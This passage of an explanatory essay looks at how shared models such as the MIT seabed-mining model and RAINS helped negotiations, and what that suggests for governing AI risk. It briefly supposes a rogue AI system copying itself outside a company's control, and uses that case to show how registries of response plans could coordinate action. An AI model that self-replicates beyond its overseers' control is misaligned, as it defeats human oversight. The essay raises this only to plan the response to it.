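The MIT model came from an American university and included the US tax system in its calculations, which made it an unlikely choice as a neutral source. But in his 1984 book on the talks, Sebenius argued that these features made the model seem more independent, because they showed that nobody had designed it for this negotiation. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the group working on the finances, reported that its experts could not have continued without an agreed set of assumptions.

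Nyhart and Dauer (1986), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*, call this an "ordained model", which the parties accept but usually haven't built. It saves time, and any party can use it to explore what would happen if the terms changed. They warn that people may feel less bound by a model they didn't help build. It can also hide assumptions and narrows the discussion to what its builders chose to include.

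It is unclear how much the model contributed. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987) write in *The Elements of Negotiation Management* that it "helped to bring consensus", but Nyhart had led the team that built it. Sebenius had worked for the American delegation. Delegates also had other reasons to settle. The mining rules were part of a treaty that also covered many other matters, such as navigation and fishing, and Nyhart and Dauer note that walking away from the mining talks was unattractive.

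Under the 1982 treaty, a company could pay either a charge on its output or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits. The share rose from 35% to 70% with the company's return on investment, so the authority could collect more from highly profitable mines without ruining less profitable ones. This arrangement was more sophisticated than a payment halfway between $60 million and nothing.

But the bargain over fees did not secure agreement on the whole mining regime. Bräuninger and König (2000), in *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, report that the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy and West Germany rejected the regime in 1982, and examine which decision-making rules different countries preferred to explain why. Delegates could use the MIT model to calculate the effect of a fee, but not to decide who should control the authority. Sebenius had warned that a model may be irrelevant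 where negotiators' basic values clash.

The industry didn't yet exist when delegates agreed on the payment terms, and it didn't develop as they had expected, either. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) wrote that the economic prospects for seabed mining seemed to be collapsing while governments were still arguing about the rules. In 1994, before the treaty came into force, a further agreement removed nearly all the payment terms that delegates had used the shared model to agree on, so those terms never applied.

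Governments have since returned to the question of what miners should pay. MIT has again supplied a model, but this time there are competing models. A brief from the International Seabed Authority (2022) cites an MIT comparison of four economic models. According to DSM Observer, a deep-sea mining news site, some stakeholders objected that MIT had assumed a long-term cobalt price close to its 2018 boom level and far above the current price.

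Such an objection can affect the whole deal. For some companies, cobalt and nickel make up more than half of projected revenue. Suppose they make up exactly half, and costs are 80% of projected revenue. If both metals sell for 20% less than assumed, revenue falls by 10% and profit falls by half. A payment that looked modest in the model could then make the mine unprofitable.

### Dividing up the cuts in acid rain

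Governments can agree on an environmental treaty without an integrated model. Sulphur from one country's power stations can fall as acid rain on another country's lakes and forests, and in 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by at least 30%. They did so without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, and governments also agreed on a framework treaty to protect the ozone layer without one. However, asking every country for the same percentage cut in sulphur takes no account of where the sulphur lands or how much it costs to remove.

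RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), was designed to account for both. It starts with each country's energy use and emissions, then estimates the cost of reducing those emissions, tracks the sulphur through the air, and calculates how much lands in each part of Europe. Users compare that amount with the critical load, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm natural ecosystems in the long term.

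A simplified example shows why this changed the negotiations. Countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. Half of A's sulphur falls on a region of sensitive lakes, but only a tenth of B's does. Removing a unit of emissions costs €1 million in either country, and protecting the lakes requires that 18 fewer units fall on the region.

| Plan | Cut by A | Cut by B | Reduction at the lakes | Total cost |
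|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts of 30% | 30 | 30 | 15 + 3 = 18 | €60 million |
| Cheapest plan | 36 | 0 | 18 + 0 = 18 | €36 million |

Finding the plan with the lowest total cost does not settle who should pay. The cheapest plan protects the lakes as well as equal cuts would and saves €24 million. But it raises A's bill from €30 million to €36 million and reduces B's to zero, so A may prefer equal cuts.

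IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* reports that negotiators used the RAINS model extensively in "optimization mode", in which it searches for the cheapest plan, before they signed a second sulphur protocol in 1994. They concentrated on a plan to close 60% of the gap between existing deposition and critical loads. The protocol gave countries different targets instead of a single percentage. Countries still bargained over the details, and the United Kingdom got until 2010 to complete its 80% cut.

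The opposing sides had several reasons to trust RAINS. Scientific organisations from both sides of the Cold War had founded IIASA, near Vienna, in 1972. Governments themselves supplied much of the information on energy use and critical loads. The model's calculations started from the year 1960, so users could compare its results for the early years with historical records. Schopp, one of the developers, lists a 1995 version that ran on an ordinary personal computer. Results from other integrated models also weighed against equal cuts, so negotiators didn't have to rely on a single team.

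IIASA, which developed RAINS, claims in *The RAINS Model* that governments could not have negotiated a later agreement on several pollutants without a model like it. The agreement was complicated enough that this may be true, but nobody can observe how the same talks would have gone without the model.

RAINS probably affected how governments divided the emission cuts more than how much they cut in total. Emissions were already falling in the early 1990s as heavy industry shrank in eastern Europe and some western countries switched from coal to gas. The economists Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta argued in 2003 that many countries' targets required little or nothing beyond what they would have done out of self-interest. If so, governments may have found the model easy to accept partly because they had to do so little extra.

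### When the answer was already in the inputs

A few years before the sulphur talks, IIASA had also produced a well-known example of misplaced trust in a model. Its seven-year study *Energy in a Finite World* (1981) used computer models to project the world's energy supply and demand to 2030 and made urgent policy recommendations. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, a working paper that IIASA itself published, Keepin (1983) concluded that some of the main findings were not scientifically justified.

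Keepin and the sociologist Brian Wynne published their criticisms more widely in 1984. Keepin's *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984) showed that several of the main results were effectively fixed in the input data and passed through the models unchanged. His sensitivity analysis also contradicted the IIASA study's claim that its projections were robust.

Suppose a model chooses the cheapest way to generate electricity. Its builders assume that nuclear power costs 5.0 cents per unit and coal 5.1 cents, and they limit nuclear power's share to 40%. The model will use nuclear power up to that limit. The builders entered the 40% themselves, though it can look like a finding when it appears in the results. If nuclear power cost 5.2 cents instead, an increase of 4%, the model would switch to coal and nuclear power's share would be zero.

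IIASA's energy researchers replied that Keepin had concentrated on the quantitative part of a much broader study. A wrong projection doesn't invalidate everything else in a report, but the detailed projections gave the policy recommendations much of their authority. The researchers also saw his critique as part of an old dispute between supporters of large-scale energy supply and supporters of conservation and small-scale sources. Schrattenholzer (1992) acknowledged in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* that critics had often attacked the scenarios and that the articles by Keepin and Wynne were still having an effect.

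It isn't always a fault when inputs determine a result. Carlsmith's 5% follows entirely from six probabilities, but anyone can see and multiply all six. Readers of the energy study had much more trouble telling which findings came from calculation and which from judgement.

### Why some models were easier to share

The same institute built RAINS and the energy study, so its reputation can't explain why RAINS became a basis for negotiation and the energy study became an example of what to avoid. The models also differed in what people could check and who could use them.

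| | MIT mining model | RAINS | IIASA energy study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people could check** | Costs and metal prices, but no working mine | Emissions and deposition since 1960 | Recent energy use, but not projections to 2030 |
| **Who could try other assumptions** | Many delegations | Governments and their advisers | Mainly the study's own team |
| **What it was for** | Comparing proposed fees | Comparing ways to divide the cuts | Projecting the world's energy supply |

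Access to the MIT model may have mattered more than its accuracy in the deep-sea mining talks. Delegates had no deep-sea mine to compare it with, and the industry's prospects soon declined, but they could all test their proposals on the same assumptions. Access to RAINS also let governments check its assumptions against measurements.

For AI, the ransomware model described earlier comes closest to meeting these conditions. But companies hold much of the evidence on how AI systems behave, so an outside modeller would depend on them for data. A company's own model would look partisan to its critics. The mining talks suggest that people might be less suspicious of a model built for some other purpose.

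Nyhart and Dauer recommend an ordained model when the parties already agree that it covers the part of reality that matters. Eva and Dan don't agree on that. When the facts themselves are disputed, Nyhart and Dauer prefer to begin without a model. A neutral scientist talks confidentially to each side's experts, then reports what they know, what they dispute and what they can't practically find out. Companies had used this procedure to divide liability for toxic substances. The recommendation rests on theory and a few cases, but it is a sensible alternative to asking both sides to fill in the same probability tables.

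### What the EU asks companies to estimate

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer than most official documents to requiring models of AI risk. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced AI models and names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

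For each risk, a company develops scenarios, models how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. Its methods must be at least state of the art, but the estimate can take several forms. For example, a company may give ranges for the probability and the damage in euros, or it may just call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high".

This flexibility is reasonable while the methods are immature, since a company forced to give a number might invent one, but it also makes companies' estimates difficult to compare. If one company calls a serious cyberattack "unlikely" and another puts the probability at 2% to 5%, an official can't tell which company is more worried, or whether they mean the same kind of attack.

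The Code doesn't require companies to use the same risk model. Each signatory chooses its own method, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and reports to the EU's AI Office. Two companies could both follow the Code and still rely on incompatible world models. The AI Office could learn a lot by giving both companies the same scenario and asking for conditional probabilities at the same steps, but the Code doesn't require this.

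### Disagreement in prose

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on more than a hundred experts to summarise the evidence for governments. The first full edition, in January 2025, and the 2026 edition both describe the experts' disagreements in prose, without a common probabilistic model. According to the 2025 edition, some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe.

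This is close to the job Nyhart and Dauer give their neutral scientist. Someone who rejects Carlsmith's premises can still recognise their own view in a sentence, and the writers don't have to average estimates that differ a hundredfold. But a minister can't tell from the words "modest likelihood" whether an expert means 1% or 10%. Suppose a safeguard costs €500 million and would halve the chance of a disaster costing €20 billion. It would prevent an expected loss of €100 million if the probability of disaster is 1%, and €1 billion if it is 10%, so on that basis alone it is worth buying only at the higher probability.

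The report could keep its prose and add an appendix in which willing experts give probabilities for a few precisely defined events, with their reasons. This would show readers whether the experts disagree about the risk or only about what to call it. Experts who object to the questions could say so instead of answering.

### What officials and companies still lack

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, before companies developed general-purpose AI. They add that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus, and that companies' new safety practices may conflict with established risk management. The 29 contributors include Murray and Wisakanto, who each lead one of the teams building engineering-style models of AI risk.

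Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems by cause. Some reflect a lack of scientific consensus. Others arise because new practices conflict with established ones, or because nobody has properly carried out a measure that experts already agree on. A shared diagram could help people locate a scientific disagreement, but it won't make a company carry out a measure. It also wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues, like existing standards, place that question in the planning stage, before anyone estimates the risk.

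Ziosi and colleagues list problems and the organisations best placed to solve them, to help people coordinate. According to a note in the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse every part of it. They could therefore agree on what needs work without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause a disaster. The list may still reduce duplicated work, which is one of Meyer's aims for diagrams.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies have concentrated on preventing disasters and neglected how they would respond together if prevention failed. Their policies set out what they will do when their own test results reach a certain level. They give much less detail about emergencies involving several organisations, such as an AI system that copies itself outside a company's control but can't improve itself any further.

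Mengesha thinks organisations may be unable to agree on probabilities but can still tell one another what they would do. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file response plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. The registry would then look for gaps and conflicts.

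For example, a cloud provider might plan to delete a rogue AI system's files immediately, while the company that built it plans to study those files to find other copies. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but together they would fail. The two organisations could discover this without discussing how likely the emergency is. But the triggers would have to be observable. "An unauthorised copy is running on another company's computers" would work better than "the system is dangerous", which Eva and Dan would interpret differently after the same test.

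### Would knowing each other's plans be enough?

Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when people didn't know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. In an invented example of how this can happen, a disaster will cost each of two AI companies 40 unless their combined spending on safeguards reaches a threshold.

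If both companies know that the threshold is 20, and one spends 10, the other can avoid a loss of 40 by spending 10 as well. If they know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60, each extra unit of spending lowers the chance of disaster by 1/60. On average, that saves the company that pays for it 40/60, or about 0.67, which is less than the 1 it costs. Neither company gains by spending on its own, although each unit saves the two of them about 1.33 in total.

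Simply publishing their plans wouldn't solve this problem, because both companies could honestly announce that they would spend nothing. A conditional promise could solve it. If each company commits to match the other's spending, every unit it spends brings in another from its rival, and it saves 1.33 for each 1 it pays. The promises have to be credible, so Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger occurred.

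A shared model could also help if it gave both companies good reason to think that the threshold was close to 20. But if the model only appeared to locate the threshold, they might spend 20 when they needed 50, and so suffer the disaster despite cooperating perfectly.

Companies may resist a registry because, as Mengesha notes, vague policies preserve their bargaining power and detailed triggers limit what managers can do under competitive pressure. Conditional rules can also weaken safety. Mengesha discusses a proposal by Anthropic under which a company could lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capability level without them. If every company had such a rule, the least careful one could set the standard for all. Nobody has yet tested whether a registry would improve coordination on AI.

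### Have models changed what funders pay for?

There seems to be no public record of an explicit model of AI risk changing a grant. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the most likely place to find such a record. It commissioned Carlsmith's report, paid for outside reviews and funded the adversarial collaboration. This shows that it considered the questions worth studying, but not that the answers changed its decisions. It made AI risk a priority in 2016, five years before Carlsmith released his report.

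Convincing evidence would show what a funder planned to do before seeing the model, what the model implied, and how the decision changed. For example, a grants officer might record a plan to split $10 million equally between research on alignment and research on resisting a takeover. After comparing how much each could lower the overall risk estimate from Carlsmith's chain of probabilities, the officer might move $3 million from one to the other and write down why. Funders may keep such records private, so the lack of a public example doesn't prove that models have had no influence.

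Outside AI, the charity evaluator GiveWell does use explicit models to decide on grants. It publishes spreadsheets that estimate how much good health programmes do per dollar, and considers the results alongside other evidence. GiveWell can revise its inputs as data arrive because researchers can count malaria deaths and run trials of bed nets, whereas a funder of alignment research can't count the catastrophes it has prevented.

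The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI risk, uses numerical estimates from evaluators who don't have to agree on a causal model. They estimate how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. Donors decide how much weight to give each evaluator, and software combines the estimates and weights into suggested grants. If Eva values research on AI systems' goals and Dan values training for operators, the fund can support both. The process is designed to favour projects that at least one evaluator is enthusiastic about.

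This approach works because money is easy to divide. A government can't split a decision about releasing an AI system between Dan, who wants it released, and Eva, who wants it withheld. Funders may therefore need a shared model less than regulators do, although a diagram could still help an evaluator explain an unusual judgement.

### The joint commitments of 2026

Two prominent joint statements from 2026 were *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees in July, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. There seems to be no public record that either was based on a shared quantified model of AI risk. Some of the people involved may have made private estimates, but those would not be a shared model.

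President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI development on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. People can support such measures whatever probability they give to catastrophe, so the accord fits Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement.

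The signed document is weak evidence of what the signatories believe, because companies can have many reasons to sign something at the White House, including a wish for good relations with the government. It also doesn't show that a shared model would have been useless. An auditor will eventually have to decide whether a company's controls are good enough, and the companies may then find that they had different standards in mind. A promise to appoint an auditor is also much easier to make than a promise to delay a profitable release.

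In 1985, governments agreed on a uniform 30% cut in sulphur emissions without a shared model. They turned to one, RAINS, when they wanted to ask more of some countries than of others and had to justify the difference. A shared model of AI risk might likewise become more useful if governments want to impose stricter limits on some AI companies than on others. Those companies will want to know why, and a model that they can all inspect and test could help officials answer them.
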